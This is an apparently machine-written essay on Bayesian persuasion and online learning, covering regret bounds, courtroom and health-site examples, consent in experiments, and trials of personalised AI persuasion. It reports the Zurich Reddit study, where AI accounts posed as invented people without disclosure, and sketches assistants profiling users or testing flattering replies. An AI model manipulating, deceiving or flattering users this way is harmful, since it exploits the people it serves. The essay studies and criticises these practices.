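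Bernasconi and colleagues show another way around the obstacle. If the sender offers a menu of signalling schemes, it can reach a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ in polynomial time. Each receiver picks the scheme she likes best given her type, and her choice reveals that type to the sender. Something similar could happen when an assistant lets its users select a personality or a style of answer, if the company designs the options with its own objective in mind.

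The hardness result also applies only when one scheme has to serve many types. For a single receiver whose beliefs and preferences the sender knows, a linear program finds the best scheme efficiently, in polynomial time. An AI system that can identify a person's type before replying therefore has an easier computation than one that must treat everyone alike.

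## What does the sender's experimenting do to the people it experiments on?

When the prosecutor searches for the judge's prior by trial and error, his regret measures the convictions he loses along the way, not the judge's mistakes. Two prosecutors can therefore have the same regret even if one helped the judge a good deal while learning and the other didn't help her at all.

### The prosecutor's losses and the judge's gains

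The table compares three values of $q$, the probability of the message "convict" when the defendant is innocent. The judge knows which scheme the prosecutor is using, and her prior of 0.3 is correct.

| Trial scheme | Judge's belief after "convict" | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Prosecutor's regret per 100 trials | Judge's gain per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, $q = 0.2$ | 0.68 | 44% | 86% | 16 | 16 |
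| Best for the prosecutor, $q = 3/7$ | 0.50 | 60% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, $q = 0.6$ | 0.42 | 0% | 70% | 60 | 0 |

With the cautious scheme, the prosecutor loses 16 convictions per 100 trials, all of innocent people, so the judge gets 16 more verdicts right. With the greedy scheme, he loses 60 and her verdicts don't improve, because she ignores a message that leaves her belief in the defendant's guilt at 0.42. Sixteen greedy trials add as much to his regret as 60 cautious ones, so his regret doesn't measure how his experimenting affects her verdicts.

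Binary search loses convictions mostly in the greedy way. Over the roughly nine trials of the five-answer search, the judge gains only about a third of one correct verdict.

No scheme can leave the judge worse off than having no information, provided that she knows the scheme and has the right prior. She can always ignore the message and acquit everyone, which makes her right 70% of the time, and she convicts only when the message makes conviction at least as likely to be right as acquittal. This guarantee holds on average, not in every case, and it protects only the judge. Without messages, every innocent defendant goes free, but under the cautious scheme she convicts 14 innocent people in every 100 trials. The harm to them enters the model only as her mistakes.

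The judge can lose the benefit of the prosecutor's early caution. If he starts at $q = 0.2$ and works his way up to 3/7, her accuracy falls from 86% to 70%, which is still no worse than before she met him. She can do worse than that if she is wrong about the scheme. A judge who mistook the greedy scheme for the cautious one would follow it and be right in only 58% of trials.

### Learning from the record

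*Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) studies a sender that has to be cautious. One of its examples is a platform that recommends content from new channels. The platform sees how good each item is before deciding whether to recommend it, but neither the platform nor its users know how often a new channel produces good ones. In the courtroom version, neither the prosecutor nor the judge would know what share of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can't learn that share from the judge's verdicts, so he has to estimate it by counting cases.

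Zu and colleagues assume that the judge follows the recommendations anyway, provided they are *persuasive*, meaning that a judge who knew the true share would find it best to follow them. They justify this requirement by appealing to reputation, since a platform serves a stream of users over a long time, and those users may be able to check afterwards whether its recommendations were good.

Their algorithm, called Robustness against Ignorance, repeats four steps.

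1. Estimate how common each state is from the cases so far.
2. Form a set of priors that are still plausible given that estimate.
3. Among the schemes that are persuasive under every prior in the set, choose the one that pays the sender most if the estimate is right.
4. Observe the new case, send the recommendation that the scheme gives, and add the case to the record.

The set contains every prior whose probabilities differ from the estimated ones by a total of at most $\epsilon_t$. With $T$ planned rounds and $|\Omega|$ possible states, the algorithm uses

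$$\epsilon_t=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{|\Omega|}{t}}\left(1+\sqrt{\Phi\log T}\right),\;2\right\},$$

where $\Phi$ is a constant that sets how careful the sender is. The set shrinks as the number of recorded cases, $t$, grows.

The prosecutor's hardest case is the lowest plausible share of guilty defendants, because "convict" is least convincing there. The table shows the calculation for a planned run of a million trials with $\Phi = 20$, assuming the record always shows exactly 30% guilty.

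| Cases on record | Plausible share of guilty defendants | Value of $q$ | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 69% | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 18% to 42% | 0.21 | 45% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 26% to 34% | 0.35 | 55% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% to 31% | 0.40 | 58% | 72% |

For roughly the first 1,700 trials, the set still includes zero, so the prosecutor has to reveal everything and the judge is never wrong. The ranges are far wider than ordinary standard errors because they have to contain the true share in every round at once. With these settings, the chance that the set misses the true share at any point in a million trials is below one in a thousand.

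Over the whole run, the prosecutor wins about 33,000 fewer convictions than if he had known the share from the start, and the judge gets about 33,000 more verdicts right. With binary search he lost about eight convictions, so she could have gained at most about eight correct verdicts. The judge does far better when the sender learns slowly and carefully than when it learns fast.

Zu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. After $t$ cases, the error in the estimate is around $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the sender's loss from staying persuasive throughout the set grows at most in proportion to the set's size. Adding up $1/\sqrt{t}$ over $T$ rounds gives about $2\sqrt{T}$. The logarithmic factor comes from requiring near certainty that the set contains the truth.

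They also construct a case where no persuasive algorithm can keep the sender's total loss below order $\sqrt{T}$. The sender wants either of two actions, each of which is the receiver's best choice only within a very narrow band of beliefs. If the sender knew the prior, it could get one of these actions every time by moving the receiver's belief to the tip of one of the bands. But even after $T$ rounds, it can't reliably tell the true prior from others about $1/\sqrt{T}$ away, and its recommendations have to be persuasive under those too. It therefore loses an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every round, for a total loss of order $\sqrt{T}$. The bound still holds if the algorithm may make unpersuasive recommendations in a small share of rounds.

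The sender does need permission to take a small risk. Zu and colleagues give an example in an online appendix to the journal version. In courtroom terms, the prosecutor knows only that the share of guilty defendants is between 1/4 and 3/4, and the true share is 1/2. If he may never risk an unpersuasive recommendation, his record is useless to him, because any record could have come from any share in that range. He has to keep $q$ at 1/3 and gets convictions in two-thirds of trials, while a prosecutor who knew the share could get one in every trial. The judge is right 83% of the time, compared with 50% if the prosecutor knew the share. If he may take a tiny risk of error, his average loss from not knowing the share shrinks towards zero as the trials accumulate, and so does the judge's gain in accuracy.

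### Trials for the benefit of later users

In another branch of the theory, the purpose of exploration is instead to find out which option is best. Someone has to try the unfamiliar options, but most people would rather leave that to others. If a platform publishes everything it has learned, an option that looks slightly worse may never be tried. The platform can withhold some of its information so that some users try that option for the benefit of those who come later.

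*Bayesian Exploration* (2016) traces this work to Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), who studied a version with two options and one person choosing at a time. In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) then found an algorithm whose regret grows at the best rate achievable even by a planner that could order people to try options. Regret is the users' total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. The algorithm also adds a fixed amount of regret at the start, which can be very large when people are hard to convince.

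Suppose a health website lists two remedies for a common complaint. Remedy A helps either 70% or 40% of people, remedy B helps either 90% or 10%, and the two rates for each remedy are equally likely. A looks better, with an average of 55% against 50%, so the first hundred users choose it. The site then learns A's true rate from their reports.

If the site publishes those reports and A's rate is 40%, the next users switch to B. But if A's rate is 70%, nobody ever tries B, even though B might help 90% of people.

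So the site sends each of the next hundred users a private recommendation instead. If A's rate is 40%, it recommends B to all of them. If A's rate is 70%, it recommends A to a random half and B to the rest. A user who receives "B" doesn't know which rate is the true one. By Bayes' rule, there is a 2/3 chance that it is 40%, so she expects A to help her with probability $\frac{2}{3}\times 0.4+\frac{1}{3}\times 0.7=0.5$, the same as B. Like the judge, she is indifferent and follows the recommendation. All later users get whichever remedy has turned out better.

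| Users | Average chance of help if the site publishes everything | Average chance of help if the site withholds the reports |
|---|---|---|
| First hundred | 55% | 55% |
| Second hundred | 60% | 55% |
| Everyone later | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Later users each gain five percentage points and the second hundred each lose five, so withholding helps more than it hurts once more than a hundred people come later. The second hundred also don't share the risk evenly. Some of them take B when A's rate is 70% and B's turns out to be 10%, even though the site knew at the time that A was the better bet for them.

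Mansour and colleagues describe their condition as a guarantee of fairness, because the experimenting doesn't lower any user's expected payoff. A user can always ignore the recommendation and choose what looked best to begin with. This is the same kind of floor the judge had, set here by what the user could expect with no website. A user in the second hundred is still worse off than if the site had told her what it could. Mansour and colleagues make a reasonable case against paying volunteers instead. Payment may attract mainly poorer patients and so distort the results, and it doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial.

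The site in this example can run so many trials because it knows the exact numbers. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) gives a more general method, which hides occasional trials among ordinary recommendations. Users will follow every recommendation if the share of trials is below a third of B's average advantage over A, where the advantage is estimated from the early reports and counted as zero whenever A looks better. Here B has a ten-point advantage half the time, for an average of 0.05, so users are guaranteed to comply if trials take up less than one round in sixty.

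Users are willing to follow the recommendations whatever the purpose of the trials. Mansour and colleagues' method can be applied to almost any learning algorithm, and they point out that a planner could use it to find the *worst* options, for instance so that legislators can ban them. Users would then rationally go along with detailed trials of bad options. In the basic model the planner wants the highest total payoff for users, and Mansour and colleagues expect companies' goals for exploration to be close to this, but the prosecutor example shows what can happen when the sender's goals are different.

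A system can sometimes learn without steering anyone. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) treats exploration as a burden that the current user bears for future users, and examines when ordinary differences between people make it unnecessary. If some visitors to the health site were allergic to A, they would choose B without being steered, and the site would still learn about B. In the class of problems the paper covers, a system that always picks what currently looks best can avoid these burdens if its data are diverse enough, although in the worst case they remain high.

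### When rounds don't start afresh

These models assume that only what the sender has learned carries over from one receiver to the next. In Zu and colleagues' model, each new case is an independent random draw and the receiver thinks only about the current round. In Mansour and colleagues' model, each user makes one choice and "leaves forever", and other users don't see what happened. Castiglioni and colleagues fix the sequence of receiver types in advance, so the sender's messages can't change who comes next or what that receiver is like. Real users remember what they heard, talk to each other and do things they can't undo.

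The scheme on the health website fails if users tell each other what the site recommended, which they are likely to do if they have access to a forum. The site recommends A only when A's rate is 70%, so a user who received "B" and meets one who received "A" knows that she should switch.

The receiver's memory matters whenever a sender returns to the same question. Suppose the defendant in the prosecutor's greedy trial will have a second hearing. The judge hears "convict" under $q = 0.6$ and acquits, which the model counts as a complete failure. But her belief in guilt has risen from 0.3 to 0.42, more than half of the way to the 0.5 at which she convicts. At the second hearing, the prosecutor can send "convict" for as many as 5/7 of the innocent defendants who reach that point, and she will convict.

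If the judge remembers both schemes and reasons perfectly, the prosecutor gains nothing from splitting the work, because $0.6\times 5/7$ is exactly 3/7, the share of cases he could have won in a single hearing. The averaging rule holds across the sequence as well as in each round. Scoring each round separately is misleading because it records a failure in the first and unusual success in the second. Similarly, if an AI system talks to the same person about the same worry for weeks, scoring each message on the immediate reaction is a poor measure of the messages' effects.

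Experiments can also change the receivers. A chat assistant that tried out flattering replies for a month might leave a user with a stronger taste for agreement. The regret formula would then compare the assistant with the best scheme for someone who already has this taste. The benchmark holds the receivers fixed when it changes the scheme, even though a different scheme might have affected them differently.

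Some actions are also irreversible. The sender's average loss may shrink over a million rounds, but that doesn't restore what a person lost in the third. If she resigned from her job because of a trial message, the consequences last far beyond the round in which the model counts them. Capping every loss at 1 per round makes the mathematics work, but it also limits how much a single bad trial can count.

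### Consent to experiments

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) were early to ask what is owed to the people such systems learn from. Their subject was autonomous experimentation, in which software runs the experiments on users. A talk based on the paper applied three principles from research ethics: respecting people's autonomy, keeping the risk to users low, and distributing that risk fairly. Bird and colleagues considered the matter urgent because such methods could reach transport and healthcare, and they warned that some common remedies might not work well.

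The theory bears most directly on how fairly risk is distributed. Under Zu and colleagues' algorithm, the earliest receivers get the most informative messages, but on the health website, an early group bears the risk and later groups benefit. We cannot tell from a system's regret which of these patterns it follows.

By 2016, companies routinely experimented on their customers. Meyer (2018), in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, reports that Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by then, and that someone using Bing was taking part in about fifteen on any given day. Her chapter also raises the ethics of failing to study customers. This is a fair point, because a company that launches an untested change exposes all its customers to it and may never learn what effect it had.

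Jeff Hancock, who worked on an experiment with Facebook's news feed, read through his hate mail and concluded that the biggest problem was probably that the experiment violated people's expectations. They thought of Facebook as a platform, and "platforms don't experiment on people". CIO's *Algorithms and experiments make strange bedfellows at SXSW* reports that he also argued researchers don't always need consent, especially when the risk to users is minimal.

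Researchers at the University of Zurich tested that argument with AI persuasion. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used semi-automated accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without disclosing that AI had written the replies. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions.

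| Condition | What the language model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from their history | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
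| Human comments, for comparison | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the replies for harmful content. According to the abstract, users never said they suspected that AI had written the replies.

The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the figures need careful interpretation. The researchers dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. The rates would be biased if people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts. People also give deltas publicly, out of courtesy as well as to report a changed mind. The model trained on past reactions had the lowest rate among the AI conditions, but it imitated human comments that had worked before rather than trying out its own and adjusting, so its result is weak evidence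 about a sender that learns online.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, iAfrica reported, and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that users had not consented and that the experiment broke the forum's rules against undisclosed AI, and Dataconomy (2025) quotes them calling the study "psychological manipulation". The accounts also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

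The researchers argued that the benefits of understanding AI persuasion outweighed the harms. They had approval from the university's ethics committee and had planned to tell the community afterward. In their abstract, they justified working in the field on the grounds that many earlier studies used paid participants who knew they were being observed, which may have changed how they responded. That is a real reason for not announcing an experiment in advance, but a much weaker one for inventing a survivor of sexual assault. In the model's terms, a reader who gave weight to that testimony was reasoning properly from a false belief about the sender, so the guarantee that information never leaves a receiver worse off doesn't cover her. It also doesn't cover the forum's other readers, whose reactions the researchers did not measure as deltas.

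The university stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal action. The university then said the researchers would not publish their results, Live Science reported. It also said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

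A university committee has no say over a company that tests a new model on some of its users, as OpenAI did before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues more broadly that social media and, increasingly, generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that bioethicists developed for medicine after the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study.

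## How much does a sender gain from knowing more about each person?

Companies that experiment on their users collect records of how different people react. In Castiglioni and colleagues' model, the sender can't apply such records to an individual, because it commits to a scheme before it knows which receiver comes next. An AI system can often identify the user before it writes a reply, and it may have access to her earlier conversations or facts from her profile.

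### Why more knowledge can't lower a committed sender's payoff

Take again the prosecutor who faces a mix of ordinary and strict judges. His choice was between a scheme that wins 60% of trials before ordinary judges but none before strict ones, and a scheme that wins a third of trials before either. If the next judge is ordinary with probability $b$, the best he can do is

$$V(b)=\max\{0.6\,b,\;1/3\}.$$

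If the prosecutor knew which kind of judge he had, he could use the right scheme each time and win a conviction with probability $0.6b+(1-b)/3$. With $b=0.8$, that knowledge raises his conviction rate from 48% to about 55%. With $b=1$, all judges are the same kind, so the knowledge adds nothing.

The argument works for any number of types. Write $b_k$ for the probability the sender gives to type $k$ and, as before, $u(\varphi,k)$ for its expected payoff from scheme $\varphi$ with that type. Then

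$$V(b)=\max_{\varphi}\sum_k b_k\,u(\varphi,k).$$

For any single scheme, the sum is a linear function of the sender's belief $b$. A maximum of linear functions is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Now suppose the sender sees some data about the receiver, which move its belief to $b^i$ with probability $w_i$. These new beliefs average back to $b$, just as the judge's posteriors average back to her prior, so convexity gives

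$$\sum_i w_i\,V(b^i)\;\ge\;V(b).$$

Behind the algebra is the fact that a sender can always ignore the data and use the scheme it would have used anyway.

The sender's gain from knowing more depends on two conditions. The sender has to draw correct conclusions from its data, because a prosecutor who mistakes a strict judge for an ordinary one loses the conviction. The receiver also has to react only to the scheme, not to the sender's knowledge of her. In the model, this second condition holds because the prosecutor commits to a scheme that the judge can see, so she has no reason to care why the prosecutor chose it. It would fail for a person who dislikes being profiled.

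The inequality also allows the gain to be zero. With $b=0.8$, suppose a colleague tells the prosecutor which kind of judge he has, and is right 70% of the time. After the tip "strict", the probability that the judge is ordinary falls to 63%. The prosecutor would switch schemes only if it fell below 5/9 (about 56%), so he ignores the tip. A tip helps him only if it is right more than about 76% of the time.

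### Simulating the receiver

*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender that, before committing to a scheme, can make up to $K$ queries to an oracle that simulates the particular receiver it is about to face. Each query consists of a scheme and a message, and the oracle returns the action this receiver would take. In practice, the oracle could be an experiment on a small share of users, a customer focus group, or a machine learning model that predicts behaviour. The sender's payoff depends only on its attempt to persuade the real receiver.

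If the prosecutor practises on a simulation, the judge never hears the test messages, so she can't defend herself by giving false verdicts in early trials.

Harris and colleagues assume two actions and receiver types that can be ordered from the most sceptical to the easiest to persuade. If one type acts on a message, every type that is easier to persuade acts on it too. So each query works like one value of $q$ in the binary search, and the sender learns which side of a threshold the receiver is on.

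The sender can choose each query after seeing the previous answers. $K$ yes-or-no answers can form at most $2^K$ sequences. Each sequence corresponds to one interval of types, and $2^K$ intervals have $2^K-1$ thresholds between them. Conversely, a sender that starts with a list of $2^K-1$ thresholds can use binary search to find the receiver's interval in $K$ queries. Two queries are therefore enough for three thresholds, and ten for 1,023.

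Harris and colleagues' algorithm finds the best list in polynomial time by solving the problem for small groups of neighbouring types and building up to the full set. It has to consider the queries together, because the best single query may be the wrong one to ask first. With four types and two queries, for example, the first query should always split the types into two pairs, since the second can then separate whichever pair is left.

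These results depend on the types lying along a single line. If the sender can ask about arbitrary groups of types, finding the best queries is NP-complete, and with three or more actions the natural extension of the algorithm no longer runs in polynomial time.

### Five judges

Harris and colleagues illustrate the model with five types. In courtroom terms, the prosecutor's trials come from five districts with different shares of guilty defendants, and each judge knows the share in her own district. The judges' beliefs in guilt are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and they hear 20%, 1%, 39%, 20% and 20% of the trials, respectively.

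A judge with belief $p$ follows "convict" if $q$ is at most $p/(1-p)$. If she follows it, she convicts with probability $p+(1-p)q$, and her chance of a correct verdict rises by $p-(1-p)q$. If the prosecutor can't tell the judges apart, he has to choose how low a belief to target.

| Most sceptical judge who still follows | Value of $q$ | Conviction rate over all trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 |
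| 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 | 3/7 | 0.383 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.396 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.361 |

His best single scheme has $q=1/4$ and earns

$$0.2\times0.625+0.01\times0.55+0.39\times0.475+0.2\times0.4=0.396.$$

The most useful single query asks whether the judge would convict at $q=3/7$. The three judges with the highest beliefs would, so he uses that value on them and wins $0.2\times0.714+0.01\times0.657+0.39\times0.6=0.383$. On the other two he uses $q=1/9$ and wins $0.2\times0.289+0.2\times0.2=0.098$. His total rises to 0.481. If he knows exactly which judge he has, he can leave each of them indifferent, and a judge with belief $p$ then convicts with probability $2p$. That gives

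$$0.2\times1+0.01\times0.8+0.39\times0.6+0.2\times0.4+0.2\times0.2=0.562.$$

| Judge's belief in guilt | Share of trials | Her gain, no query | Her gain, one query | Her gain, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.375 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 39% | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gain | | 0.126 | 0.081 | 0 |
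| Prosecutor's conviction rate | | 0.396 | 0.481 | 0.562 |

The judges gain on average as long as the prosecutor has to treat them alike. To persuade the judge with belief 0.2, he must send everyone fairly honest messages, which benefits the judges whom less honest messages would have persuaded. They lose this benefit as he learns to tell the judges apart.

However, a judge can benefit when the prosecutor learns more. The judge with belief 0.2 gains nothing from the single scheme, because it leaves her indifferent. After one query, the prosecutor knows only that she is one of the two most sceptical judges. He has to satisfy the judge with belief 0.1 as well, so he misleads both of them less often, which raises the 0.2 judge's gain to 0.111. Her gain returns to zero once he can identify her.

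With two queries, the prosecutor reaches 0.561, because three thresholds separate all the judges except those with beliefs 0.4 and 0.3. Two yes-or-no answers are therefore worth 99% as much as full knowledge. If he had to choose both queries in advance, he would reach only 0.538.

A real simulator would make mistakes. Harris and colleagues' sender allows for them by treating each receiver as slightly more sceptical than the simulation suggests, which is similar to the safety margin in Li and Lin's method. The sender's loss then grows in proportion to the size of the usual error and to the chance of a larger one.

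### What regret leaves out

The usual regret measure compares the sender with the best single scheme, which has a conviction rate of 0.396 here. A no-regret sender that uses one scheme at a time for everybody would approach that rate, and by this measure it would then have no room to improve. But a prosecutor who can identify each judge raises the rate by a further 0.166, or 166 more convictions in every 1,000 trials, so his regret over those trials would be −166.

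So the learning rates for a mixed crowd describe how fast a sender approaches a payoff at which the judges still gain 0.126 on average. They don't cover a sender that goes on to target each judge and takes away all of that gain. Low regret in a deployed system would be weak evidence that it had reached the limit of its persuasive power, unless the benchmark let the scheme vary with what the system knows about each user. This problem doesn't arise with one returning receiver, because the best single scheme for her is already tailored to her.

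### When a platform knows what will look good

At worst, the fully informed prosecutor leaves a judge no better off than she would be without him. Users do worse than that in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025). In its model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price it chooses, and she slowly learns from use whether the product is good. Some bad products are *glossy*, meaning that for a while they look better than they are, perhaps because of attractive packaging, a hidden cost or benefits that come before the drawbacks.

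In the working paper behind the article, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), a good product never produces bad news. A bad product without gloss produces bad news at a constant rate, and the first piece reveals that the product is bad. Gloss blocks bad news until the gloss wears off, which also happens at a constant rate. The platform charges whatever the user currently believes the product is worth, so its income depends on her optimism.

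Acemoglu and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy, and the platform offers the product the user rates highest until bad news arrives. In the second, the platform has learned which products are glossy from the behaviour of similar users. In both, the user knows that some products are glossy and reasons by Bayes' rule. Her only mistake, in the second, is not realising that the platform knows which ones are glossy, so she draws no conclusion from what it offers her.

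Suppose half of all products are good, a quarter are bad and glossy, and a quarter are bad without gloss. A good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one nothing, so she starts by paying 0.5. If the platform doesn't know which products are glossy, she breaks even on average. If it knows and steers her to the products without gloss, two-thirds of what she gets is good, and she gains 0.17 per purchase at the opening price. If it steers her to the glossy ones, which are all bad, she loses 0.5 per purchase.

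The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. One in three of the products without gloss is bad, and once bad news reveals that a product is bad, the platform can no longer charge for it. But if a product has lasting gloss, the user hears nothing bad about it, takes that as a good sign, and pays more and more, up to 0.67 if the gloss never wears off. If the gloss fades within days, the same product is certain to disappoint her soon, and the platform does better by avoiding it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge makes users better off on average when gloss is short-lived enough and worse off when it lasts long enough, though the platform profits in both cases.

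They also find that having more products to choose from can leave the user worse off. With the proportions above, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Each additional product raises the platform's profit and lowers the user's welfare if gloss lasts, the products look about equally good at the start, and there are already enough of them.

If this carries over to AI assistants, the danger depends on how soon a user finds out that a reply was bad. A programmer may discover within minutes that a suggested change doesn't work. A founder who starts a doomed business with an assistant's encouragement may not find out for a year that the encouragement was a mistake, and may keep coming back for more until then. An assistant that can predict which encouragement the founder will like could therefore do more harm than one that can predict which code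 the programmer will accept.

### Experiments on personalised persuasion

In both models, a sender can gain from knowing its audience. Experiments have mostly tested the narrower claim that an AI system persuades people better when it has some facts about them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, and participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition on a five-point scale before and after.

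In the headline result, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with human opponents who had no such data. Because that comparison changes both the debater and the data, only comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates their value. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as significant, with $P=0.04$. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* replaced that figure because of a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, with $P=0.07$.

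With only 150 debates in each of the two conditions, the experiment was too small to distinguish no effect from a doubling of the odds, so the corrected result doesn't show that the data were useless. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

Other trials had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short appeals for cancer charities by having people divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in an invented scenario that nobody had prior opinions about. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, people discussed relationship problems with a language model every day for five days.

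| Trial | Participants | What the AI system or writer knew | Result against no personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts | Odds of greater agreement 49% higher, not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, Study 1 | 658 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | No significant gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, Study 2 | 642 | The same | 13.7% of the bonus per appeal, against 11.1% |
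| *Personalized to Persuade* | 407 | Personal context, with a warm or neutral tone | The neutral assistant without context persuaded best |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Earlier conversations, or a long survey | Lower uptake of advice at first, no difference in closeness or in acceptance of impossible suggestions |

The one significant gain in the table is weak evidence that personalisation made the *AI system* more persuasive. Caffier and colleagues averaged the gain over appeals by people and by an AI model. They reused the model's appeals from Study 1, where personalisation had brought no significant gain, but changed the human writers, who now addressed people like themselves and competed for a bonus. Participants in Study 2 also rated the model's personalised and generic appeals almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

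The trial by Akbulut and colleagues tests whether being known makes people more receptive to a model that isn't trying to sell anything or win an argument. People in both personalised groups said afterwards that the model had tailored its responses to them, but they felt no closer to it than the control group did. After the first session, they were also less inclined than the control group to take its advice. The model had no memories at that point, so memories can't explain this result in the memory group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's instructions on how to personalise may have caused it. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

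Two exploratory results from the same trial suggest the opposite. People whose model remembered earlier sessions accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a final task, and the number of personal details they revealed rose faster from day to day. Both effects were small, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons. If the second effect is real, memory helps a system collect more of the data that personalisation needs.

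Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones, including on how much they would pay or donate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a result that personalised conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months, but that figure is for the whole conversation and doesn't show how much personalising added. Personal data made almost no difference in the Reddit experiment, and *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personalising had only a small effect in experiments with 76,977 people.

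Most of this evidence is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

### Why the measured gains may be small

The gains from demographic facts may be small because the data are weak. It's hard to predict from a person's age and political affiliation what she thinks of school uniforms, and harder to predict which argument would change her mind. Even somewhat informative data can be useless to the sender if they never change what the sender does, as with the prosecutor's colleague, whose tips are right 70% of the time. Small gains from demographic facts therefore don't rule out large gains from a year of someone's conversations.

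The model may also use good data badly. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's attributes, even with more attributes or different ones. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may have misjudged what narrow demographic groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend the result but stress that they tested one model with one style of prompt, and that the result might be a lower bound. Salvi and colleagues' debates also fit the idea that the model uses data badly, since GPT-4 wrote in a very similar style whether or not it had personal data.

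Training a model on each person's preferences might help. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred a model fine-tuned this way to one that only had facts about them in its prompt. But people can prefer a reply without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) measures how persuasive an assistant seems separately from how far people's attitudes move, because earlier experiments had changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated.

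People may also differ too little in what persuades them for knowledge about individuals to help. If the same argument works best on everyone, then $V(b)$ is a single linear function and the sender gains nothing from knowing more about each person, however accurate that knowledge is. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment is also compatible with this, because the generic messages were persuasive.

Caffier and colleagues helped to separate these explanations by testing *false* personalisation, in which people saw appeals written for someone unlike them, such as an appeal to young, left-leaning, non-religious women shown to an older, religious, right-leaning man. Participants rated such appeals from the AI model as clearly less persuasive than generic or correctly matched ones. So people differ in what they respond to, but a good generic appeal did about as well with each group as an appeal written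 for it. A sender with unreliable data would therefore risk losing more from a mismatch than it could gain from a match.

None of these trials tests the five-judge result directly. The prosecutor gains by misleading some judges more often than others. The trials mostly varied the argument or the tone, and did not measure whether a system tells credulous people more falsehoods than sceptical ones. A direct test would need to give the system private information and a conflict of interest, and record what it disclosed to each person.

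*Personalized to Persuade* reports lower persuasion when the system used personal context. This is consistent with the theorem that a sender never does worse by knowing more, because a sender that understood its audience would have left that context out. But it shows that an actual system can persuade less when it uses what it knows, either because it uses the information clumsily or because people react badly to being known.

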